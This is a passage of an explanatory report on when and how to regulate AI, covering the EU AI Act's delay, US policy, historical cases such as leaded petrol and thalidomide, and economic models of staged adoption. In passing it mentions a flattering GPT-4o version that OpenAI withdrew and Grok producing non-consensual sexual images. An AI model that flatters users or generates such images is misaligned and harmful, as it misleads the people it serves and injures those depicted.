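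Economic and political aims mattered too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. When the Council of the EU then approved it in June 2026, a minister from Cyprus, which held the presidency, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". This shows that lawmakers weighed competitiveness as well as practical problems, though it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay, because the standards would have been late anyway.

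In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards or other support became available, and no later than the dates in the table. Lawmakers also rejected this flexible timetable and made those dates fixed. Companies can now plan for a known date, and a slow standards committee cannot postpone the duties by itself. But the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

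The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The high-risk duties for hiring and similar uses would have started six days later. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money to meet a deadline that no longer applied.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU mostly gave itself more time without fixing this. If she is right, the same complaints will return in 2027. A regulator who thinks the requirements are sound would also have reason to worry, because each postponement gives companies grounds to expect another.

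### The United States

The United States had no comparable federal law in late 2026. President Biden ordered AI safety measures in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal agencies apply existing law in their own fields, such as medical devices and consumer protection, and the White House accord of September 2026 relies on developers' promises. Some states have gone further. California, for example, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such state laws in court, though the Senate had voted 99 to 1 a few months earlier to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. The United States therefore lacks a general AI law partly because of a dispute about whether to have one and who should write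 it.

### What existing law can do

Some laws already apply to a new tool when it arrives. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that the internet needed no special field of law, any more than horses do. The general law of contracts, theft and injury covers people who sell horses, steal them or get kicked by them. On this view, existing law also covers fraud committed with a chatbot and a company's leak of customer data through an AI agent.

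Two early cases support Easterbrook. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked it under the GDPR, which was already years old. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

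In both cases, someone could see the problem and knew which company to hold responsible. The Canadian passenger had a record of the conversation and a specific sum to claim. But an applicant rejected by a biased tool may have strong rights under discrimination law and no reason to suspect that anyone has broken it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision.

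The injured factory workers Ogburn described had a similar problem. Negligence law covered them from the start, but claims were slow and legal costs used up much of the money. A law's existence is therefore weak evidence that it protects people. Better evidence would be how many of the people harmed receive a remedy, how long they wait and whether companies become more careful.

### The case for permitting innovation first

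The American policy analyst Adam Thierer draws a different conclusion from the pacing problem. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that governments should generally let people try new technologies and intervene in advance only if there is a strong case that serious harm will follow. He reasons that regulators cannot foresee most effects of a new tool, and that if they restrict it because of imagined harms, nobody will learn what benefits it would have brought. In his view, courts, existing regulators, competitors and users can respond to real problems when they appear.

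Thierer also complains that many scholars call for early control without explaining what regulators should do. The criticism is fair, because an official told to "act sooner" still has to decide which tools to restrict and what evidence to demand. Thierer accepts that society can influence technology, and expects people to adapt to AI by trial and error, as they have to earlier inventions.

Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma was to learn from mistakes, much as Thierer recommends, although Thierer treats the dilemma as an implicit argument for controlling technologies while they are young. But Thierer trusts people to adapt, while Collingridge thought they often cannot unless someone has kept the technology easy to change. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought competition could reduce the number of alternatives, because companies race to improve one version of a technology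 and stop exploring others.

Trial and error works well for a bad writing assistant, which its user can abandon after a week, but badly when the harm falls on someone else or cannot be reversed. The ban came too late for the women in Grok's images, who could not undo the images' distribution. Their case weakens the assumption that later correction is good enough for every kind of harm, though it does not show that the EU was wrong to let companies release image generators, since most of their uses are harmless.

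Repeating that law cannot keep up is also dangerous, because legislators who believe it may stop trying, which would make the claim seem true. Companies that prefer not to have rules benefit from this belief whether or not it is true. Marchant used the pacing problem to argue for faster and more flexible rulemaking, while Thierer uses it to argue for fewer rules made in advance. The speed of technology alone can't justify both conclusions, so their disagreement is about how harmful and how reversible mistakes will be.

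### Four different legal problems

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has argued that "keeping up" is too vague a description of what law has to do. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she distinguished four problems that new technology can create:

- **A new activity may need its own rule.** The EU's ban on systems that make sexual images without consent is an example.
- **Existing law may be unclear.** If an agent accepts a contract that its user never read, a court may have to decide whether the user is bound.
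- **A rule may cover too much or too little.** A law that protects letters and phone calls may leave out messages between a person and a chatbot.
- **A rule may lose its purpose.** A requirement for a rear-view mirror does nothing in a car without a driver.

Different institutions can solve these problems at different speeds. A court can settle an unclear rule in a single case, while a new ban usually needs a legislature. A rule that has lost its purpose may do little harm for years. A government would therefore learn very little about what to do next from an average delay across all four problems.

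Bennett Moses's approach is also a partial answer to Thierer. Earlier lawmakers wrote existing law with other technologies in mind, so leaving it alone is not neutral. It may forbid a harmless new use or permit a dangerous one. But her list doesn't support a special law for every invention. In later work she argued that "technology" is a poor target for regulation, since what usually matters is the harm, not the device that causes it. For instance, a rule against unfair hiring can cover both a biased manager and a biased program, and it does not go out of date when the program changes.

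### When a rule comes too early

Early rules can also aim at the wrong thing. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal unchanged in 2022, its AI law would have been on time but would have lacked a chapter on the models behind ChatGPT. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists broad, weakly defined capabilities among the kinds of risk that have been especially hard to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description well.

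The final Act has a similar weakness. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so imposes extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is easy to check, but it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. Reasoning models can do more by working longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. A fixed threshold can therefore exclude a dangerous model or impose extra duties on a harmless one.

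The EU made this rule fairly easy to correct. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model below it. Other mistakes took longer to fix. The original definition of a "safety component" risked treating some AI features as high-risk merely because they were part of a regulated product. The 2026 amendment made clear that a feature meant only for convenience or better performance does not count as having a safety function. The amendment passed about eight months after the Commission proposed it, even though the EU was rushing to finish before August.

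## What happened when earlier technologies outran their safeguards?

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, a year after a chemist warned the government that it would endanger public health. The last country to sell it for road vehicles stopped in 2021. In other cases the danger turned out to be small or imaginary, and the precautions cost more than they saved.

Four dates make such histories easier to compare: when the product came into wide use, when someone gave a credible warning, when an effective rule began, and when the harmful use ended.

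| | Wide use | Warning | Effective rule | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 | 1986 or 1995 |
| Shoe-fitting X-ray machines, United States | 1920s | 1940s | 1957 | About the 1970s |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 1957 | 1961 | None before withdrawal | 1961 |

The date when leaded petrol left the American market is debatable. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, writes that it was gone by 1986, while Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the end of the phase-out to 1995. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had briefly banned its sale in the 1920s.

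### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors were looking for a cure for engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. The chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon prevented it, at a cost of a penny per gallon. Drivers got more power without doing anything differently. Kovarik reports that Midgley expected profits of about $36 million a year.

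Alcohol also prevented engine knock. Midgley had promoted a blend containing 30% alcohol in 1921, though making the alcohol from farm waste would have cost about two dollars a gallon. By April 1925, when his company had invested in lead, he was telling fellow chemists that no other material would work.

In 1922, Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned that lead dust would likely linger near the ground on busy streets. When the US Public Health Service asked General Motors about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had "no actual experimental data". In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of severe lead poisoning within about a week, and the news reached front pages around the world.

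The Public Health Service called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, answered that 27 months of public use should already have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that the additive's manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, was paying him as a consultant. His argument was also weak, because two years without obvious cases is little evidence about an injury that builds up slowly and nobody is testing for.

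Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months they studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep investigating, but it did not. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

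The leading researcher was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with other workers at the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it was natural and harmless. But the second group worked in the same contaminated place. If lead lowers IQ by six points in one group and five in the other, comparing them will show a loss of only one point. Kehoe later found lead in Mexican farmers too, and took this as further proof that it was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged that view with evidence that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors.

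By then, replacing leaded petrol was difficult. At least 70% of American petrol contained lead by the mid-1930s, and Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers that used alcohol in other fuels. In 1936 a federal agency ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. This is an example of lock-in, but it fits the Collingridge dilemma poorly, because experts had foreseen the harm while it was still easy to choose another fuel.

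Leaded petrol was phased out partly for a reason unrelated to health. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced that it would fit cars with catalytic converters to meet a new clean-air law. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule based on health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead, and it issued one in 1973. An industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, about 33 times the EPA's estimate. The rule survived a court challenge in 1976. West Germany had already limited lead in petrol from 1972, and Japan was the first country to regulate it, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

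Children bore much of the harm, because lead damages the developing brain. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, though manufacturers had also removed lead from food cans and household paint. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports a United Nations estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

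### Shoe-fitting X-ray machines

From the 1920s, shoe shops in the United States, Britain and several other countries used X-ray machines to show customers the bones of their feet inside new shoes. The customer stood at a wooden cabinet, put both feet into an opening and looked down through a viewing hole. Two more holes let a parent and the sales assistant look too.

Shoe-fitting X-ray machines gave parents what looked like scientific proof that a shoe fitted, entertained children, and gave shops something to advertise. An assistant could learn much the same by pressing the toe of the shoe with a thumb, so customers would have lost very little by giving up the machines.

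Each look exposed the feet to radiation, some of which also reached the rest of the body. Assistants stood beside the machine all day and sometimes put their hands in the beam. One saleswoman developed a skin disease after ten years of this, and a shoe model lost a leg to a radiation burn. The total harm may have been small, but nobody knows how many cancers the machines caused, because a cancer might appear decades later and shops kept no record of how much radiation anyone had received.

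Doctors had known since the early 1900s that X-rays could cause burns and cancer, but warnings about shoe-fitting X-ray machines came mainly in the 1940s. In 1946 an American standards body recommended that no child should have more than 12 exposures a year. Shops could not apply that limit properly because assistants could not know how often a child had been X-rayed in other shops. The limit also did not protect the assistants. One who fitted 15 customers a day, 250 days a year, would be beside the machine 3,750 times a year, though usually outside the main beam.

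In 1949 a leading medical journal published measurements of the radiation from shoe-fitting X-ray machines and a warning about their uncontrolled use. Pennsylvania banned the machines in 1957, and more than 30 states had done so by 1970. In 1981 an inspector found one still in use in a West Virginia department store.

Only eight years passed between the published measurements and the first state ban on shoe-fitting X-ray machines, compared with about half a century for leaded petrol. One likely reason is that no company controlled the evidence, since any physicist with a radiation meter could test a machine in a shop. The ban also did little harm to business, because shoe shops could manage without the machines and few companies depended on them. Two cases are not enough to tell which reason mattered more.

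### A law that may have been too cautious

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The defects were distinctive and appeared within months, so doctors could trace them to the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks of a doctor's warning in November 1961.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept thalidomide off the American market under existing law, but the scandal helped to pass a stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had to decide within 180 days.

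In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this law cost patients more than it saved them. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula no company had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to the years before it, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

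Peltzman then compared what patients lost by not having those drugs with what they saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

That result depends heavily on the model's prediction that the number of new drugs would recover after falling from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. If the number had stayed at 27, the estimated loss due to the law would be about 11 drugs a year, not 25. A comparison with Britain somewhat supports Peltzman's result. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so a worldwide shortage of new ideas cannot explain the whole fall.

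The 5% to 10% figure also omits the law's effect on drug safety, which Peltzman examined in a longer study. His main method inferred a drug's value from what people bought, which is a serious problem because a patient who would have recovered anyway may credit a useless pill. Reason, a libertarian magazine that admired the work, expected the FDA's defenders to reject the idea that consumers can judge whether a drug is effective. Peltzman still found a net loss when he repeated the calculation with experts' ratings of the drugs.

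McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal. A 1977 essay in *Regulation*, then published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for such research among policy specialists. Later economists who compared the United States with Britain also found that regulation had slowed American drug development, but they did not attribute the whole decline to it.

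More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic is an extreme case, and few delayed drugs would bring benefits nearly that large, but it shows how much harm waiting can do. That harm is also hard to see, because a patient who dies while a useful drug is under review usually never learns that the drug existed.

### How often are warnings wrong?

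Historians write about disasters but seldom about new products that proved harmless, which makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose that 10 of 100 new products are dangerous, and that experts warn against nine of the dangerous products and 45 of the 90 safe ones. Someone who studies only the disasters will find that a warning came before 90% of them, but only nine of the 54 warnings, or 17%, were right.

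The European Environment Agency, an EU body, studied this problem in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two collections of case studies. The first, from 2001, covered 14 cases in which authorities acted too late, including asbestos and overfishing. It drew 12 lessons from them, such as monitoring health over the long term, comparing a product with its alternatives, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for full proof. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency told authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times", not hindsight. It also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include.

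The second collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to fill that gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms or overregulation. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was not there. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

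| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody had regulated the product | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on food irradiation, extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than expected, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme.

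Hansen and Tickner's count does not support their broad conclusion that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. They took most of the cases from a few books and reports by critics of regulation, so the count shows how well those critics' examples held up, not how often precautions are unnecessary. If all 32 unsettled cases later proved harmless, false alarms would make up 41% of the list. One of the 32 was the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that they probably do not.

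The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm but did not lead to regulation. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse it, but no government restricted the vaccine, so the case does not count. A commentary published by Cambridge Network criticised this part of the definition and called the "high confidence" test subjective. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

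Still, the review is embarrassing for the critics. They had every reason to choose their best examples, yet nearly a third of those were real dangers, including ozone depletion and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

The agency looked for expert authors with substantial involvement in their subjects, which raises a similar question of balance. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, had done the research on children's intelligence that the industry attacked. He knew the dispute well but was not a neutral judge of it. The fall in blood lead is stronger evidence because it does not depend on his account.

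The swine flu programme shows that caution can mean moving fast. After a new flu strain infected a group of soldiers in New Jersey and killed one, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials stopped the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It had struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

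One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned. That would have let officials wait to decide whether to vaccinate, but people might have died while the doses were on their way. Hansen and Tickner count the programme as a false alarm but doubt it was a mistake, given what scientists knew at the time.

### How far the comparison with software holds

The harm from leaded petrol was hard to stop because it appeared late, it fell on millions of people who could not tell they had been harmed, and the industry controlled the evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the 2001 collection's view that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. With leaded petrol, these two problems are hard to separate, because politicians had little independent research to act on until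 the 1960s.

AI tools can have the same features. A biased hiring tool does, for example, when its developer holds the test results. But outsiders can often examine an AI product once it is on sale, as they did with the agent OpenClaw within weeks of it becoming popular. In that respect, many AI tools are more like the X-ray machines than leaded petrol.

Developers can also change software remotely. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while officials had to remove X-ray machines from shops one at a time, and lead from old exhaust fumes is still in the soil. But developers can't remotely change downloaded models or recall leaked letters, and a faulty update can reach millions of users at once.

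The other large difference is speed. Leaded petrol took more than a decade to reach 70% of the American market, while the number of OpenClaw installations visible on the internet grew about twentyfold in less than a week. Leaded petrol also stayed the same while scientists studied it, whereas OpenClaw has had a new release about every two days. At that rate, a seven-month inquiry like the one into leaded petrol would end with findings about a version roughly 100 releases old.

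## When is it better to wait, and when to adopt?

Waiting is worthwhile when people will learn something while they wait that could change their decision, and when an early mistake would be hard to undo. Economists who have modeled this choice for AI reach conflicting conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

### The value of keeping a choice open

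Suppose an employer is considering using an AI tool for the next two years. The tool brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also causes harm worth 25 a year. The expected harm is 7.5 a year, so the expected net benefit is 2.5 a year, or 5 over two years. On that calculation, the employer should start now.

Suppose instead that the employer could not stop using the tool once it starts, and that a one-year review would show for certain whether the tool is harmful. An employer that waits gains nothing in the first year. In the second year it adopts the tool only if the review finds it harmless, which gives it a 70% chance of gaining 10. Waiting is therefore worth 7, compared with 5 for starting now. Deciding after the review raises the second year's expected value from 2.5 to 7, and this increase of 4.5 is the option value. It exceeds the expected gain of 2.5 that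 the employer gives up in the first year.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reasoning in a 1974 paper about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. They showed that people who only compare average benefits with average harms will make irreversible commitments too readily, even if they do not mind taking risks.

Small changes to the example make starting now the better choice. If the employer can use the tool during the review and drop it afterwards, starting now is worth 9.5, with an expected gain of 2.5 in the first year and 7 in the second. Starting now remains better as long as the chance of getting stuck with a harmful tool is below about 56%. If the review would catch only half of harmful tools, waiting is worth 4.75, slightly less than starting now with no way to drop the tool. If nobody learns anything during the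 year of waiting, the employer loses the 2.5 it could have expected to gain that year.

### A rule for a whole economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. In the model, a disaster happens if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Some of the sectors using the new technology can then switch back to the old one, while others are stuck with the new one and its damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen.

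When the damage is large enough that society would want to go back after a disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*ₒ, *Q*ₙ | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
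| *g*ₒ, *g*ₙ | Yearly growth in the quality of each technology | 1% and 3% |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 5% |
| μ | Current belief that the technology is the kind that leads to disaster | 20% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 4% |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot go back afterwards | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage for each unit of the new technology's quality | 2 |

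The left side of the rule is the extra output from using the new technology now, 1.2 − 1 = 0.20 a year. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. Dividing by ρ − *g* converts a growing yearly amount into its total value today. A sector that gets stuck loses the old output, worth 1/0.04 = 25. It also suffers damage of 2.4 a year from a technology that produces 1.2, a net loss of 1.2 a year worth 1.2/0.02 = 60. The whole loss is 85.

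The yearly chance of that loss is 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.4%, which makes the expected loss 0.34 a year. This is more than the gain of 0.20, so society should wait.

It should not wait forever, because the belief μ falls with each year without a disaster, reaching about 14% after ten. If both technologies kept their present quality, adoption would become worthwhile after about 16 years, when μ fell just below 12%. But if they improve at the rates in the table, the yearly gain grows too, which shortens the wait to about four and a half years.

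### Why a firm would not wait

In a 2023 draft of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman derive the rule for a private firm. It is the same inequality with δ replaced by γ, the part of the damage that the firm itself bears.

If the firm bears 60% of the damage, γ is 1.2 and its loss from getting stuck is 25 + 12 = 37. Its expected loss is 0.148 a year, which is less than 0.20, so it adopts immediately. With these numbers, any firm that bears less than about 71% of the damage would do the same. The example also meets the draft's condition that γ is at least as large as α, which ensures that the firm would want to go back after a disaster. If firms bore much less of the damage, some might keep using the technology even after a disaster.

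The draft assumes that the firm keeps the technology's entire output as profit. In practice, a firm may pass much of the gain on to customers, which gives it less reason to hurry. The example may therefore exaggerate how early firms adopt.

Firms may also adopt AI early for some of its most dangerous uses, because those uses can be profitable. A social media platform, for example, could profit from disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that differ by sector. A government that lacks the information to set such taxes could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

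The draft also includes an example in which full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. These results depend on assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as recommended dates. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting belief at 20%, double the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, and they chose the range of damage, from one to five times a sector's output, without measuring it.

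### Why faster growth can mean a later start

It can be better to wait longer before adopting a technology that improves faster, because the damage grows along with its capabilities. In the worked example, raising the new technology's growth from 3% to 4% a year doubles the total value of the net damage from 60 to 120 and raises the expected loss from 0.34 to 0.58 a year. The gain from using the technology also increases sooner, but not by enough to compensate, so the wait rises from about four and a half years to about eight.

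Faster growth also makes a short delay less important. If a technology improves quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay at the beginning removes only a small part of it.

A large advantage today is a reason to adopt a tool, even though rapid future improvement is a reason to wait if the technology may prove very harmful. The earlier point that society loses more by delaying more capable tools therefore still holds. If the new technology in the example started at 1.4 instead of 1.2, the gain would be 0.40 a year and the expected loss 0.38, so society should adopt it immediately.

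The result depends on the assumption that damage grows in proportion to capability and is at least as large as the technology's benefits. Faster growth could favour earlier adoption if the damage were smaller, or if regulation or better design could prevent the harmful uses.

### Harms that people discover only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people become more confident over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. That assumption is reasonable for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory. But if every hospital waited ten years before using a diagnostic tool, the wait would produce no evidence about what happens when doctors begin to rely on it.

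The economist Joshua Gans (2024) bases his objection on this point in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He separates "lab learning", which doesn't require real-world use, from learning by doing. In his two-period model of learning by doing, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover a harm before the second.

Suppose the employer in the opening example has many offices, no review can reveal the harm, and the chance of discovering it in the first year equals the share of offices that use the tool. If the employer can drop the tool later, it should start everywhere, even if the chance of harm is 45%. It loses 1.25 on average in the first year but learns whether the tool is harmful, and it gains 5.5 on average in the second year, whereas never starting gains nothing. Early use is better until the chance of harm reaches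 about 57%.

If the employer can't withdraw the tool from an office that has started using it, it is often best to start in only some offices. When the chance of harm is 30%, the employer should start in about 78% of them. When the chance is 42%, the tool does more harm than good on average, but starting in about 46% of offices is still better than not starting, because the employer can extend the tool to the rest if no harm appears. An employer that expected to learn nothing from the first offices would start everywhere at 30% and nowhere at 42%.

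Gans's general results follow the same pattern. The table shows how each kind of learning changes early adoption, compared with when nobody can learn anything. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists may adopt more |
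| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists do not change |

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues that laboratory tests are weakest when a tool changes how people behave. A test might show that generative AI makes schoolwork harder to assess and discourages students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. He recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

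The weakness of his model is its assumption that full use for one period reveals any harm. The history of leaded petrol shows that widespread use reveals a harm only if the harm appears soon enough, someone is measuring it, and that person can publish the results.

### Testing on a limited group

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a product to everyone or must begin with a beta test with a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

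They prefer this to making developers pay for harm, because developers and regulators may disagree in good faith about the danger. Suppose a product would earn its developer 5 and might cause harm of 25 to other people. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30% and the developer puts it at 5%. A developer liable for all the harm expects to pay 1.25, so it releases the product. The regulator expects harm of 7.5, more than the product would earn.

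A regulator can use a tax based on its own estimate to stop a release it expects to be harmful. But such a tax generally can't produce a test of the right size, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes. If the regulator asked the developer what it believes, the developer could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is.

A test also exposes its users, and the people around them, to possible harm. In the model, each additional tester adds less information than the one before. For example, if the chance of getting an answer rises with the square root of the number of testers, a quarter of the full sample gives half the full sample's chance. An optimistic developer that ignores harm to outsiders will tend to test on too many people, so the regulator has to limit the number of testers.

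Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a real example of limited deployment before wider release. It shows that a developer will sometimes limit deployment voluntarily, but it doesn't show that developers choose the right number of users or that an outside regulator could judge the results.

If a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a simpler rule: allow the product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. In Gans's model, a small start is still useful in that case because its result can guide a later expansion, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues treat the irreversible release as a single decision.

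Economists also disagree about whether to rely on liability. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making companies pay for harm after it occurs often works better than banning a technology in advance, partly because the alternative technology may turn out to be harmful too. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the developers in their model underestimate the harm. An earlier version of their paper found that testing or approval was not enough, and that combining mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome. The change between versions is a reason to check the assumptions of any one of these models before taking policy advice from it.

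### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A larger trial is more likely to include someone affected by a rare fault, but a harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in the first month, however many people use the tool.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot later scale it down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it gains more than its share from success or bears less than its share of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learnt or how strong its motives for taking risks are.

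One analysis compares policies by their outcome in the worst case for what the firm might know or want. The best policy by this measure is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives. A regulator might, for instance, allow 10,000 users in the first year and 100,000 in the second if no serious harm appears, but keep the limit at 10,000 if it does.

To find the cap, the regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, using only what it knows. If the firm knows nothing more, no policy can do better than following that pace, so the resulting outcome is an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. The rest of the proof shows that a better-informed firm never makes the outcome worse. The cap prevents the firm from going faster, so it can only go slower. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any delay the firm prefers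 is also good for society.

A regulator might also be tempted to abandon its policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive cap is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

A drawback of this guarantee is that a firm with excellent private evidence that its product is safe must still obey the cap until the regulator also learns that it is safe. If most firms had such evidence, a looser policy could do better on average, though it would do worse in the worst case.

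The theorem also does not give a number of users or a date. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, and that the evidence may still be some way from justifying any such policy.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

**Reversibility.** In the worked example of Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, a sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology. If that chance were below about 29%, society should adopt immediately. How easily people can stop using an AI tool is therefore one of the most important facts to establish. Downloadable models are the clearest case of irreversibility, because nobody can recall the copies. But even a hosted model can be hard to remove once hundreds of millions of people depend on it, as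 an article in Lawfare points out.

Even after people stop using a tool, the harm it has already caused may remain. For example, disconnecting an AI agent from a mailbox does not undo a leak. In the model, a sector that goes back to the old technology suffers no lasting damage. Suppose instead that the disaster also causes a one-off harm, worth 10, in every sector using the technology when it strikes. This adds 0.08 a year to the expected loss. With only a 20% chance of getting stuck, the total would then be about 0.22, and society should wait after all.

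The models treat AI as one stable technology that people learn about over time, but AI products change often. If every major release reset the estimated chance of a disaster to 20%, years without a disaster would provide no reassurance. In the example, society would then wait almost seven years instead of four and a half, and would adopt only because the technology had become much more useful.

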